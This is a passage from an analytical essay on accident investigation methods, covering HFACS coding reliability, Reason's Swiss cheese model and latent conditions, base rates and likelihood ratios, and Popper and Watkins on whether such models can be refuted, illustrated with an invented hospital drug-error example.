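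The inventors of HFACS, Shappell and Wiegmann, were also involved in these studies. Other researchers had complained that the early evidence came only from the inventors. Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers, and he and Wiegmann co-wrote the 2016 article. Ergai recruited her coders from courses run by a company called HFACS Inc. To limit the instructors' influence, she did not let them help write the questionnaire or see it. Still, a study by an independent team, using a similar course and unedited findings, would be more convincing, whatever the results.

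### Are organizational holes harder to agree on?

Ergai's results do not show more agreement about what a nurse did than about the culture or management of her hospital, although one might expect them to. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement from the first session for each level and each category within it.

| Level | Agreement on the level | Agreement on each category |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | Skill-based error 0.56; decision error 0.46; perceptual error 0.72; routine violation 0.76; exceptional violation 0.63 |
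| Preconditions | 0.80 | Physical environment 0.82; technological environment 0.65; adverse mental state 0.68; adverse physiological state 0.63; physical or mental limitations 0.73; communication, coordination and planning 0.78; fitness for duty 0.73 |
| Unsafe supervision | 0.73 | Inadequate supervision 0.51; planned inappropriate operations 0.49; failure to correct a known problem 0.82; supervisory violation 0.53 |
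| Organizational influences | 0.80 | Resource management 0.62; organizational climate 0.80; organizational process 0.69 |

Coders recognized organizational influences almost as consistently as unsafe acts. When they had to choose a category, they were slightly more consistent on the organizational ones, which averaged 0.70, than on the unsafe acts, which averaged 0.63. Supervision was the level they coded least consistently, and decision error had the lowest figure of any category.

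The result for organizational climate is surprising because "climate" sounds like the vaguest item on the list. Shappell and Wiegmann use it for an organization's structure, policies and culture. The coders' shared training may have made up for the vague word. Or a statement about a company's culture may be easy to match with a category about culture, in which case the coders were mostly recognizing words.

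Much of the disagreement was between neighboring categories. For one statement, 66.4 percent of coders chose decision error and 31.2 percent chose skill-based error. For another, 54.4 percent chose inadequate supervision and 35.2 percent chose communication. These distinctions affect what an organization does next. If the nurse's attention slipped, making the ampoules look different should help. If she did not know about the new packaging, the hospital could tell its staff about it. If a manager reads only the code, the choice of fix will depend on who assigned it.

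Whether these levels of agreement are good enough depends on the standard. All 19 categories are "moderate" or better on Landis and Koch's scale, but on Krippendorff's, three are reliable, seven are tentative and nine are unreliable. Ergai judges agreement too low in five categories: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, and supervisory violation.

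Three of those five are among the categories that investigators use most. Ergai's review of earlier work reports that skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act in most industries, often followed by decision errors, and that inadequate supervision was the most common problem at the supervisory level. Her questionnaire had five statements for every category, so the five categories made up about a quarter of the test. They would probably make up more of a real accident database, which would lower overall agreement.

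Even if investigators agree on how to classify organizational factors, they may not look for them. Ergai notes that most accident reports contain few findings about supervision or the organization because investigators seldom examine those levels. Aas's study of Norwegian offshore accidents is an exception, with figures of 74 percent for organizational influences and 4 percent for unsafe acts. Ergai presents these as shares of accidents with at least one such factor, but the percentages for the four levels add up to exactly 100, so they look more like shares of all the factors found. Either way, they differ greatly from the figures for other industries. We can't tell from the codes alone whether the accidents were unusual or the investigators had unusual interests.

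### Was the hole there, and did it matter?

High agreement shows that people can use a category consistently, but not that the factor was present or contributed to the accident. Ergai's coders never saw the evidence for any of the 95 statements, so they would have agreed just as well about how to classify the Katmai captain's decision if the statement describing it had been false.

Coders can even agree on the wrong category. Ergai wrote five statements for each one, but the coders' most popular choices put six under perceptual error and only four under technological environment. The misplaced statement seems to be one that 58.4 percent called a perceptual error and 26.4 percent attributed to technology. Most of them agreed, and by the questionnaire's own design they were mistaken. (Ergai did mark this statement as one that still combined more than one cause.)

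According to Ergai, Dekker complained in 2001 that HFACS does not explain why an operator made an error and only moves the error further up the organization. For example, an investigator who codes the vacant posts as a failure of resource management has identified where in the hospital the problem lay, but has not explained how the vacancies led a nurse to sign for a check she had not done, or established whether they did.

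The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates air, rail and marine accidents, took a different approach. In a 2008 report for the bureau, Walker and Bills set out three tests for any factor that an investigator proposes. A factor passes the test of existence if there is enough evidence that it was present. It passes the test of influence if it contributed, meaning that the accident, or another contributing factor, would probably not have occurred without it. A factor that fails the test of influence can still pass the test of importance if it matters enough for future safety to belong in the report.

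The bureau also changed its vocabulary. Its investigators write about "contributing safety factors" instead of causes. They call Reason's defenses "risk controls" and replace his active and latent failures with individual actions, local conditions and organizational influences. With these terms, an investigator can record that a nurse signed a sheet, or that a ward had two nurses on duty, without first deciding that somebody failed.

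On the hospital ward, short staffing easily passes the test of existence, because the roster shows it. The test of influence is harder, because the investigator has to ask whether the second nurse would probably have looked at the ampoule on a fully staffed ward. If old sheets and interviews show that she checks properly on full shifts and skips the check on short-staffed ones, that supports the claim that short staffing had an influence. If she signs without looking every night, the vacancies probably made little difference to her check, although they may still have hurried her colleague. An alarm elsewhere on the ward that nobody trusts would fail the test of influence, since it had nothing to do with this injection, but it could pass the test of importance.

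An investigator could use the Australian tests to decide whether a finding belongs in the report, and the HFACS categories to help people compare it with findings from other accidents. Using only the categories is risky because a code looks equally authoritative whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak.

The test of influence still requires judgment about what would have happened otherwise, and two investigators could honestly disagree about the second nurse. Researchers could check how well the test works by giving several trained investigators the same full case file, with interviews, rosters and records. The file would include some real but irrelevant problems, such as a broken refrigerator in a room that nobody entered that night. Each investigator would list the factors that contributed and explain why. If they often listed the refrigerator, the test would be too lenient, even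 if they all agreed.

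## Can latent conditions be found in any organization?

Even if investigators have good evidence of a latent condition and agree on what to call it, they may have found something that most organizations have. Young, Shorrock and colleagues raised this objection at a conference of air safety investigators in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (2004), a version of which appeared in the investigators' magazine, ISASI Forum (2005). "Every organisation can be investigated and there will always be room for improvement", they wrote, whether or not the shortcomings had anything to do with the accident. They also thought that investigators who feel obliged to find latent conditions can miss cases where a front-line error mattered most.

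### The landing at Bangkok

Their main example is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in September 1999. Nobody on board reported a serious injury. The approach had gone badly, and just before touchdown the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to go around (climb away and try again). About four seconds later the captain decided to land after all and pulled back the thrust levers, without announcing his decision or taking over the controls. The plane touched down too far along the runway and slid on the standing water.

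The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the accident using Reason's model and found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for landing on waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues accept that these deficiencies existed but think the inquiry should have focused on why the captain reversed a decision that pilots are not supposed to reverse. They argue that if his act was irrational, none of the latent failures are relevant.

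That goes too far, because better training for wet runways might have helped the crew stop the plane even if it hadn't stopped the captain from changing his mind. Whether the poor training passes the test of influence that the bureau later adopted depends on how the crew landed and braked, as well as on the decision to land.

Young and colleagues are more convincing about what the inquiry neglected. They could not see why the bureau's report described the captain's reversal as considered. They thought he was under stress and almost certainly tired, and that he may have panicked. An investigator who goes straight to the training manuals might never ask about stress, fatigue or panic. But asking why the captain was tired could lead to the airline's rosters, which would be another latent condition.

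Young and colleagues based their argument on a handful of well-known accidents that they chose themselves, so their evidence can show that the search for latent conditions sometimes misleads investigators, but not how often. They did not want to abandon the model. They thought it suited many railway accidents and the Challenger disaster, where investigators traced the faults back nine years and the crew could have done nothing. They also did not want investigators to stop at blaming the pilot. Twenty years later, Young was still arguing for deeper inquiries. In *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation*, Young (2024) calls errors the starting point of an investigation and not its conclusion.

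Reason himself accepted that latent conditions exist in all organizations, whatever their accident record. According to Young and colleagues, he went further in two talks in late 2003, saying that the presence of "remote factors", those furthest back in the chain of causes, does not distinguish accidents from normal operation, and that only factors closer to the event do. This concession doesn't cover every latent condition. In the hospital ward example, national pay policy for nurses is a remote factor, but the look-alike ampoules were close to the event, in the cupboard that the nurse opened.

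### How much does a finding tell you?

To learn whether short staffing makes accidents more likely, you need to know its base rate, which is how common it is in places that have not had an accident. The likelihood ratio is the share of accident sites with the condition divided by the share of comparable accident-free sites with it. If the ratio is 1, finding the condition doesn't help predict whether a site will have an accident.

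Imagine 10,000 similar wards, of which 100 have a serious drug accident in a given year, so a ward picked at random has a 1 percent risk. Inspectors check every ward for two conditions. They find rushed nurses on 95 percent of wards with an accident and 90 percent of wards without one. They find look-alike ampoules in the same cupboard on 60 percent of wards with an accident and 10 percent of the others. This invented example shows how much the base rate matters.

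| | Rushed nurses | Look-alike ampoules |
|---|---|---|
| Wards with the condition, out of 100 with an accident | 95 | 60 |
| Wards with the condition, out of 9,900 without an accident | 8,910 | 990 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 6 |
| Risk of an accident on a ward with the condition | 1.05% | 5.7% |
| Risk of an accident on a ward without it | 0.50% | 0.45% |

Of the 9,005 wards with rushed nurses, 95 had an accident, a risk of 1.05 percent. Of the 1,050 wards with look-alike ampoules, 60 had an accident, a risk of 5.7 percent.

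The likelihood ratio gives the same answers. Before the inspection, the odds of an accident on any ward are 1 to 99. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

rushed nurses: 1/99 × 1.056 = 0.0107, a risk of 1.05 percent

look-alike ampoules: 1/99 × 6 = 0.0606, a risk of 5.7 percent

Finding rushed nurses barely changes the estimate, while finding look-alike ampoules makes it nearly six times as high. Someone who read only the accident reports would think rushed nurses mattered more, because they would appear in 95 of the reports and the ampoules in only 60.

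A long list of common conditions doesn't help much either. Suppose an investigator finds ten conditions on one ward, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.056. If they are independent, together they raise the risk from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, still far less than the ampoules do alone. Conditions such as understaffing and fatigue tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower.

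Young and colleagues give a real case where the base rate is missing. A book that Reason co-wrote traced an accident involving the windscreen of a BAC 1-11 airliner to a series of latent failings, including low stocks of parts and poorly labeled drawers. These may well have contributed. But to find out whether poor labels make such accidents more likely, someone would also have to check the labels at maintenance bases that had no such accident.

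They would also have to search equally hard everywhere. Suppose nurses are rushed on 95 percent of wards, both among those that had an accident and among those that didn't. Investigators who study the accidents thoroughly find this every time, but auditors who make routine checks of the accident-free wards miss about one case in twenty and report 90 percent. The difference between 95 and 90 percent then comes entirely from how hard each group searched. To produce the difference for the ampoules in the same way, the auditors would have to miss five cases out of six. That could happen if they never opened the cupboards, but a large difference is generally harder to attribute to unequal searching than a small one.

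### How far back should an investigator look?

There are nearly always more latent conditions to find, so the number found depends partly on how hard investigators look. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason wrote in 1988 that any accident analysis was likely to reveal latent conditions, and that deeper investigations would focus on them more.

The second nurse on the hospital ward was too busy to check the ampoule because the ward was two nurses short. It was short because the hospital had not filled its vacancies, perhaps because the pay was poor, and the pay was poor because the government had set it. Each of these explanations may be true, but each step back also covers more hospitals that had no accident. Only some wards were two nurses short that night, but many more have vacancies. A national pay scale applies to every public hospital in the country, so its likelihood ratio there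 is exactly 1.

The facts of the accident do not determine where the investigator should stop looking for causes. *Stop Rules*, a blog post by The Human Diver, describes a 2010 study that interviewed 22 investigators from rail, shipping, road transport, the nuclear industry, workplace safety and patient safety. They most often said they stopped when they could formulate a remedy.

This is a sensible rule for preventing accidents, but it makes the finding depend on what the investigator can change. A hospital's safety team can rearrange the cupboard, so it may stop at the ampoules, while a national inspectorate can recommend minimum staffing and may continue to the vacancies. Both might be right about what contributed, but a researcher who later compared their reports could mistake a difference between the investigators for a difference between the accidents.

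People also stop looking for an accident's cause for less practical reasons. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, the opening chapter of a book by Hollnagel, borrows a remark from Nietzsche to argue that they tend to stop at the first explanation that makes the unknown familiar. What counts as familiar depends on training. A manager who has never heard of Reason may stop at a careless nurse, while one who has attended several talks on the Swiss cheese model may stop at a shortage of staff.

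The investigator's method can also determine where the investigation stops. An analyst who works up through the levels of HFACS normally stops at organizational influences, even if a regulator or a drug manufacturer also contributed.

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen, the factors they covered, and the steps they prescribed. The factors were generally people, technology, organization and information. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their accident model. Those causes then usually become specific problems to fix, which the researchers call "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". If a hospital's investigation form has a box for management but none for packaging design, the investigator will probably write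 something about management, and the hospital will then try to fix that.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) warns that investigators rarely recognize explicitly the models behind their methods. This makes the problem harder to correct, because investigators can't allow for an assumption they don't know they are making.

A study of manuals can show what investigators are told to look for, but not how closely they follow those instructions. A direct test would give the same accident file to two groups of investigators with different manuals and compare their findings. The available evidence is weaker. In *Accident investigation*, a Swedish master's thesis, Andersson and Luoma found that investigations using a specific method identified more underlying causes, though some without one identified them too. The investigations also differed in purpose, focus and size, so Andersson and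 Luoma did not conclude that the method caused the difference.

In practice, as Ergai noted, many investigators do not seem to look very far upstream. *Learning from accident investigations*, a comparison of accident reports from three countries, found that most of the causes in all three countries were at the micro level rather than the macro level of regulators and relations between organizations. About half of the recommendations concerned human factors. Interviews with the investigation boards suggested that a board with a broader mandate has more scope to examine an accident from several perspectives.

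These results count against the idea that investigators always end up blaming management, but they do not refute the claim that an investigator who looks hard enough can always find something to blame there. They also create another problem for calculating a likelihood ratio from published reports. If 30 percent of reports mention short staffing, 30 percent of the wards may have been short-staffed, or all of them may have been and only 30 percent of the investigators checked the roster.

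### What do observers find when nothing goes wrong?

McCulloch and Catchpole point out in *A three-dimensional model of error and safety in surgical health care microsystems* that existing models of harm come mainly from theory and from the analysis of individual incidents. Neither provides a base rate of latent conditions, which requires observing ordinary work.

Airlines do this with Line Operations Safety Audits. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record the threats the crew faces, such as bad weather or a late runway change, along with the crew's errors and how the crew deals with both. The airline agrees not to use the observations to punish the pilots. Observers commonly record errors on flights that land without trouble.

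Surgical researchers have used a similar approach. In one study, observers used checklists, notes and video to record everything that went wrong in 24 successful heart operations on children. They counted 366 failures, about 15 per operation, including problems with communication and coordination, equipment, and perfusion (keeping the patient's blood circulating during surgery). They also recorded a relaxed safety culture. Catchpole (2007), in *Improving patient safety by identifying latent failures in successful operations*, likewise looked for failures in successful orthopedic operations and heart operations on children.

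These studies suggest that the base rate problem affects errors by frontline workers as well as latent conditions. An investigator who looks for a misunderstanding between the surgeon and the anesthetist in the record of a failed operation will probably find one, but the same is true of a successful operation. Finding that the crew made an error therefore does as little to show what sets accidents apart as finding that the company was short of staff.

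More specific errors may be much stronger evidence. Young and colleagues could reasonably reply that captains seldom order a go-around and then silently cancel it four seconds later. If so, the likelihood ratio for that act could be very high. But the ratio depends on how often captains do this on flights that end safely, and Young and colleagues give no figures for that. Reason's remark that only factors close to the event distinguish accidents from normal operation needs the same kind of evidence.

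Observing normal work reveals much less about latent conditions. An observer in an operating room can notice that a nurse misheard an instruction, but can't see why the hospital bought a particular pump or whether it filled its vacancies. Some of what the observers recorded, such as equipment problems, may have come from decisions like these, but a pump could also be faulty because someone dropped it that morning.

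The number of cases is also smaller than it looks. Twenty-four operations provide 24 chances to see whether a team miscommunicates. But if all 24 took place in the same hospital, they had the same senior managers, purchasing policy and budget, so the sample for conditions like these is one hospital. Estimating how common such conditions are would require studying many hospitals rather than more operations in the same one.

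The rate of problems in successful operations is only half of the likelihood ratio. Even if observers find equipment problems in most successful operations, those problems could still be harmful, since they may be worse or more frequent in the operations that fail. Researchers could compare the two groups if they had a record of every operation, whatever its outcome. Bowermaster, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Application of the aviation black box principle in pediatric cardiac surgery*, set out to track failures of all sizes in the operating room, which is the sort of record needed. Researchers would also have to count the same things. Those who watch surgery record "minor problems", "operating problems" or "surgical flow disruptions", and pooling figures for categories that may not match is risky.

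A better comparison for latent conditions would start with 50 wards that had a serious drug accident and, for each one, four similar wards in other hospitals that did not. Researchers would collect rosters, purchasing records and cupboard photographs from the month before each accident, using the same month for the four matching wards. Inspectors would review all 250 files with the same checklist, spending the same amount of time on each. They would not know which wards had the accidents, so hindsight could not influence what they saw or make them search harder where somebody had been hurt. The comparison would show whether a condition was more common in the wards that had accidents, but not whether it caused them, because wards with look-alike ampoules might also have worse lighting.

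### Is a common condition still worth fixing?

Someone who defends the concept of latent conditions can accept all of this and still want to fix them, because a condition can exist almost everywhere and still be a cause of the accidents that do happen. Even Young and colleagues do not dispute Reason's case for removing latent conditions in advance. They also accept that searching for them has led to useful recommendations, even where the conditions had little to do with the accident.

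The invented wards show how strong this reply can be. Suppose that rushing causes the difference in risk between wards with rushed nurses and wards without. If nurses on every ward had enough time, every ward's risk would be 0.50 percent, and accidents would fall from 100 a year to about 50. On the same assumption about look-alike ampoules, removing them instead would reduce accidents to about 45. So rushing, with a likelihood ratio of almost 1, matters nearly as much as the ampoules, with a ratio of 6.

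Hiring nurses takes more work. The hospitals would have to fix 9,005 wards to prevent the first 50 accidents, or about 180 wards per accident, compared with about 19 for the ampoules. Changing a supplier is also probably cheaper than hiring nurses. A high likelihood ratio is therefore a good reason to fix a condition first, but a low one doesn't show that the condition is harmless. The case for hiring the nurses also depends on the difference between 95 and 90 percent, which a slightly careless audit could have produced.

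Oxygen is the extreme example. It is present in every building, whether or not the building catches fire, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A fire investigator who reported its presence would not help the owners tell which of their buildings was most at risk. But building fires need oxygen, and removing it prevents fires, which is why engineers fill the space above flammable liquids in storage tanks with nitrogen.

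However, people learned that oxygen feeds a flame by cutting off the air and seeing the flame go out, not by reading fire reports. Every building that burned down also had a postal address, so in the reports the address would look just as important as the oxygen. The comparison shows that a universal condition can be a cause, but a defender of latent conditions still needs some way to tell whether short staffing helps cause accidents, as oxygen does fires, or is merely present when they happen, like the address.

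Some latent conditions pass this test easily. After a train crashed at Waterfall in Australia in 2003, an inquiry examined the deadman's pedal, which is supposed to stop the train if the driver can no longer control it. According to Young and colleagues, the inquiry found that the weight of a driver's legs was enough to hold the pedal down. Every train with the same pedal would have had the same fault, including those that never crashed, so comparing these trains would not have revealed it. But an engineer can check for the fault by putting a weight on the pedal and seeing whether the brakes come on.

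Short staffing takes longer to test, but a hospital could add nurses to randomly chosen wards and see whether the staff there skip fewer checks. That would provide evidence about the checks within months, without waiting for enough patients to be harmed. A relaxed safety culture seems harder to test this way, because someone would first have to say what removing it would involve and how the hospital would know it was gone.

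## Could any evidence refute the model?

If a hospital added nurses to randomly chosen wards and the staff there skipped just as many checks, that would be evidence against short staffing as a cause of skipped checks, but not against latent conditions in general, because an investigator could still suspect the packaging, the training or the shift pattern. The strongest form of the claim behind the Swiss cheese model is that every accident has at least one latent condition that contributed to it. Reason said only "nearly always", but the strong form is simpler, and its main difficulty also affects his more cautious version.

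### "Every" and "some"

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out something that people could observe. "All ravens are black" rules out a white raven, so a single sighting of one would refute it. A sighting would prove the claim "There is a white raven somewhere", but a failed search could not refute it, because the raven might be somewhere else.

Statements that combine "all" with "some" are harder still to test. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), gave the example "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere". Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who called himself a convinced Popperian, wrote the general form of these statements in logical notation:

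∀x ∃y R(x, y)

This means "for every x there is some y such that x and y are related by R". In the claim about accidents, x is an accident, y is a latent condition, and R means that y contributed to x.

A single counterexample would refute the claim that latent conditions contribute to every accident. But to confirm one, an investigator would have to rule out every feature of design, management and resources that could have played a part. Proving the claim would require examining every accident, including future ones.

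The table applies Watkins's comparison of four kinds of statement to the hospital ward.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists in a particular place | There are look-alike ampoules in this cupboard today | Yes | Yes |
| All | Nurses skip checks on every short-staffed ward | No | Yes |
| Some | Somewhere, a hospital keeps look-alike ampoules together | Yes | No |
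| Every and some | For every accident, some latent condition contributed | No | No |

The first and third examples differ only in how much there is to search. Watkins illustrated this with a mermaid. If she exists in a stretch of sea and you can search all of it, you are certain to find her. If you can search only a random tenth of it, your chance is 0.1. If there is no limit on where she might be, your chance is zero, so failing to find her is no evidence that she doesn't exist.

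A failed search for latent conditions can therefore be good evidence if the claim has limits. Suppose an investigator thinks it is as likely as not that a contributing condition shows up somewhere in the ward's records for the past year. She would recognize it if she saw it, and it could be anywhere in the records. If she reads 90 percent of them and finds nothing, the probability that it is in the rest is

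(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09

or 9 percent. If she reads only 10 percent, the probability is still 47 percent. But people who say that some latent condition always contributes seldom add "and it will be in last year's records". The condition might be a decision that the drug manufacturer made 20 years ago, and then the ward's records are a very small part of the sea.

Reason's qualifier "nearly always" doesn't remove this difficulty. It means that a single accident without a latent condition wouldn't be a problem for his claim, but 40 in a sample of 100 would be. Someone would still have to show that each of the 40 had no latent condition.

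### Why a long list of cases doesn't help

Watkins compared claims of this form to the claim that a house is haunted. A ghost-watcher who hears rustling and sees a shape move has some confirmation, but if he sees and hears nothing, he hasn't refuted the claim, because ghosts are often invisible. Watkins called the grander claims of this type "haunted-universe doctrines". His example was determinism, the belief that strict laws govern every event, including those for which nobody has found a law.

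The comparison fits latent conditions uncomfortably well. If investigators find one, it counts as another case supporting the model, and if they don't, they may not have looked far enough.

Watkins wrote that to test whether all swans are white, you should ask a swan keeper whether he has ever seen one that wasn't white, rather than how many white swans he has seen. Similarly, a safety trainer may have a hundred accident reports that all mention latent conditions, but it would be more useful to know whether she has ever seen an accident without one, and how she would recognize it. If she can't describe such an accident, the hundred reports are much weaker evidence than they seem.

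The philosopher Carl Hempel disagreed with Watkins. He thought that claims such as "every substance is soluble in some solvent" were empirical, because suitable observations could confirm or disconfirm them. Watkins replied that no set of failed attempts shows a substance to be insoluble, since someone may still find a solvent. Watkins was strictly right, but the example of the ward's records suggests that Hempel had a point too. A thorough search of the likely places should lower an investigator's confidence that there is something to find, even if it can't prove that there isn't.

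Watkins did not think these claims were meaningless. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "gold is insoluble". Similarly, the claim about latent conditions contradicts the explanation that a captain panicked and nothing about his airline contributed. Young and colleagues wanted the Bangkok investigators to consider that sort of explanation.

Such a claim can also be a useful guide. A doctor who is sure that a disease has a cure will keep looking after others have given up, and Watkins thought such stubbornness sometimes helped science. An investigator who is sure that something lies behind every slip is less likely to stop at blaming a "careless nurse". But Watkins pointed out that the doctor could have made a claim that might fail, such as that three years of hard research would find a cure. An investigator could similarly say in advance which records she will search and for how long.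 If she found nothing, she would report that no latent condition seemed to have contributed.

### True by definition?

If a hole is whatever let the hazard through, no investigation could refute the claim that the holes line up. The hazard in every accident must have passed through a hole in every layer because of what "hole" means, just as every bachelor must be unmarried because of what "bachelor" means.

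Hopkins defends the model partly by saying that every barrier failure was necessary for the accident, because any one barrier would have prevented it if it had worked as intended. This claim could be an empirical finding or true by definition, depending on what "worked as intended" means.

Suppose the pharmacy had put the wrong label on an ampoule. The second nurse reads the label carefully, compares it with the prescription, and signs. She has done everything the hospital's procedure requires, but the patient still gets the wrong drug. An investigator could say that the check had a hole because it couldn't detect a false label, or that it was never a defense against false labels and so was not one of the layers. The accident fits the Swiss cheese model under either explanation.

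The hospital can avoid this by defining a hole before anything goes wrong. Suppose it says that the second check has a hole when the nurse does not read the label or does not compare it with the prescription. By that definition, this accident got past a layer that had no hole, so the claim that every accident passes through a hole in every layer would be false. The hospital would also learn that its nurses can carry out the check correctly and still miss a dangerous error.

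### What the model's authors conceded

*Revisiting the "Swiss Cheese" Model of Accidents*, a 2006 report by Reason, Hollnagel and Pariès for the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, concedes that standard scientific methods cannot refute the model, but says it was never meant to be scientific on that level. The report also distinguishes three uses of the model: communicating, analyzing accidents, and measuring safety. The excuse that the model was never meant to be scientific in this way is much better for some of these uses than for others.

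The Swiss cheese model is best for communication. A trainer who draws slices of cheese to explain why a hospital needs more than one safeguard isn't making a prediction, so it would be odd to ask her for an experiment that could refute the drawing. If the drawing didn't help people work together, that would be a reason to use a different one, but it wouldn't show that the model was false.

An accident investigator can use the Swiss cheese model as a reminder to ask about staffing, training and purchasing. A reminder can't be false, so evidence can't refute the model when it's used this way. But if she concludes that short staffing contributed to an accident, records or interviews could show that she was wrong.

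Hopkins defends the model's use in analysis differently. He argues that preventing accidents does not require predicting the future. Investigators look for "but-for" causes, without which the accident would not have happened, and recommend changes that should make similar accidents less likely. He contrasts but-for causes with sufficient causes, which guarantee an outcome and would let people predict it.

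He is right that a hospital can separate two look-alike drugs without knowing when a nurse would next have confused them. But his defense still depends on the prediction that nurses will confuse the drugs less often afterward. If they mix them up just as often, the recommendation didn't work, even if the packaging was a but-for cause of the first accident. This could happen if, for instance, the nurses started to rely on where the drugs are kept and stopped reading the labels.

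Hopkins also accepts that every incident has an infinite number of but-for causes. For example, an injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home that day. Hopkins advises investigators to concentrate on causes that somebody can control. This is good practical advice, but it makes the general claim about latent conditions almost impossible to refute, because the infinite causes will nearly always include some long-standing feature of management that somebody could have changed.

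However scientific the model was meant to be, using it for measurement requires evidence. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason argued in 1988 that a limited set of indicators could show how safe any organization is, just as doctors use heart rate and blood pressure to judge a patient's health. But there would be far less reason to measure blood pressure if people with high readings didn't have more strokes. Similarly, if a hospital scores its wards for latent conditions and spends money on those with the worst scores, it is assuming that those wards are more dangerous than the others. If that is false, the hospital may be spending its money on the wrong wards.

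### Reason's five hypotheses

Reason did make some testable claims. His 1988 paper on "resident pathogens", his early name for latent conditions, contained several hypotheses, and Larouzee and Le Coze list five. The table gives an observation that would count against each one and the terms someone would have to define first.

| Hypothesis | What would count against it | What needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
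| The more pathogens a system has, the more likely an accident is | Among similar hospitals, those with more pathogens have no more accidents over the next few years | A pathogen, how to count them, and what makes hospitals similar |
| The more complex a system is, the more pathogens it can contain | Equally thorough inspections find as many pathogens in simple systems as in complex ones | Complexity, without using the number of pathogens |
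| A simpler system with poorer defenses is more vulnerable to pathogens than a complex one with better defenses | With the same number of pathogens, the simpler systems have no more accidents | The quality of defenses, without using the accident record |
| The higher people are in the hierarchy, the more potential they have to create pathogens | Senior managers' decisions lead to no more pathogens than junior managers' decisions | How to trace a pathogen to a decision, and what counts as one decision |
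| People can detect pathogens in advance, whereas active errors are hard to predict | Inspectors miss the conditions that later contribute to accidents, or predict errors just as well | Detection, and how many conditions an inspector may list |

The first three hypotheses are harder to test together than separately. Suppose a large teaching hospital has twice as many pathogens as a small clinic but fewer accidents per thousand injections. This seems to refute the first hypothesis, but a supporter of the model could cite the third and reply that the teaching hospital has better defenses. If the only evidence for those better defenses is the lower accident rate, the reply would fit any figures. Researchers would have to rate the defenses before looking at the accident record, for example by hiding a wrongly labeled training ampoule among the stock and seeing whether anyone noticed.

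The second hypothesis is also hard to test because it is about how many pathogens a system can contain. A complex hospital with very few pathogens would not refute it, since the hospital could still have room for more. The observation in the table counts against the hypothesis only if we add the reasonable assumption that systems tend to fill up, so that those with more room have more pathogens.

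The fourth hypothesis has the same trouble with the word "potential" and the same counting problem, since a hiring freeze that leaves each of 40 wards one nurse short could count as one pathogen or 40. A hospital also has many more ward managers than directors, so the ward managers could create most of its pathogens even if each director creates far more than each ward manager. Reason's hypothesis is about individuals, so the comparison should be per person or per decision.

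The fifth hypothesis is the most important for prevention, because Reason's approach only works if inspectors can find the right conditions in advance. An inspector who lists everything on a ward that could be better will nearly always have listed whatever an investigator later blames. A fair test would have her choose the five most dangerous conditions from a checklist of 20. If an investigator who hadn't seen her list later picked one condition from the same checklist as the main contributor to an accident, it would be among her five a quarter of the time by chance. To pass, she would have to do clearly better than that over many accidents.

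A fair test of whether latent conditions are more predictable than active errors would ask for the same level of detail about both. It is easy to predict that nurses will sometimes confuse two ampoules that look the same, but nobody can predict that a particular nurse will take the wrong one next Tuesday at 3 a.m. If an inspector has to name the exact error but only a general type of latent condition, latent conditions will look much more predictable.

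Reason's hypotheses therefore range from fairly clear to rather vague. The first and last are worth testing, and researchers have tried to find out whether conditions measured in advance predict accidents. But each test needs definitions that the hypotheses do not provide, so a supporter of the model can always blame a negative result on the researchers' definitions.

### A similar argument about complacency

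Human factors researchers have had much the same dispute about their own concepts. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel used complacency as their main example. Suppose an autopilot fails, the pilot doesn't notice in time, and investigators conclude that he was complacent. If their only evidence is that he didn't notice, they have given his failure a new name without explaining it.

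Dekker and Hollnagel called concepts like this folk models. They complained that people use them to replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that people easily stretch them to cover situations they were never meant for. Critics have made all three complaints about latent conditions. Two years later, Hollnagel and his coauthors accepted that the Swiss cheese model could not be refuted either.

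Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They cited many experiments on these three concepts and argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be measured through behavior, physical signs and self-reports. For example, researchers can pause a flight simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are. A pilot may answer poorly even when the flight is going well. The researchers can then test whether pilots who answered poorly have more trouble when the autopilot fails. If they don't, that is evidence against the importance of situation awareness, at least as measured this way.

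This is a good answer for concepts that researchers measure before anything goes wrong. It helps less when an investigator concludes from a dead pilot's flight data that he had lost situation awareness, because she can't ask him where the other aircraft were. The existence of a good laboratory test doesn't strengthen her conclusion, even though she uses the same term as the researchers.

Some latent conditions could meet the standard that Parasuraman and his colleagues set. Anyone can count a ward's vacant posts or look in its cupboard for ampoules that are easily confused, without knowing whether a patient has been harmed. "Inadequate supervision" is more like complacency, because an investigator may infer it from a nurse's skipped check and then use it to explain why she skipped it. To avoid this circular reasoning, the hospital would need a separate measure of supervision, such as how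 often the ward manager had watched the nurses check an injection in the previous month.

### Testable claims within an untestable framework

Popper searched the history of science for theories that consisted only of a claim that something exists. According to Watkins, every candidate he found was part of a larger theory that could be tested. One was the claim that there is an element with atomic number 72. On its own, this claim could not be refuted by any failed search. But chemists also had a theory of how the elements are related, which suggested what this one would be like and where to look. They found it in zirconium minerals in 1923 and named it hafnium.

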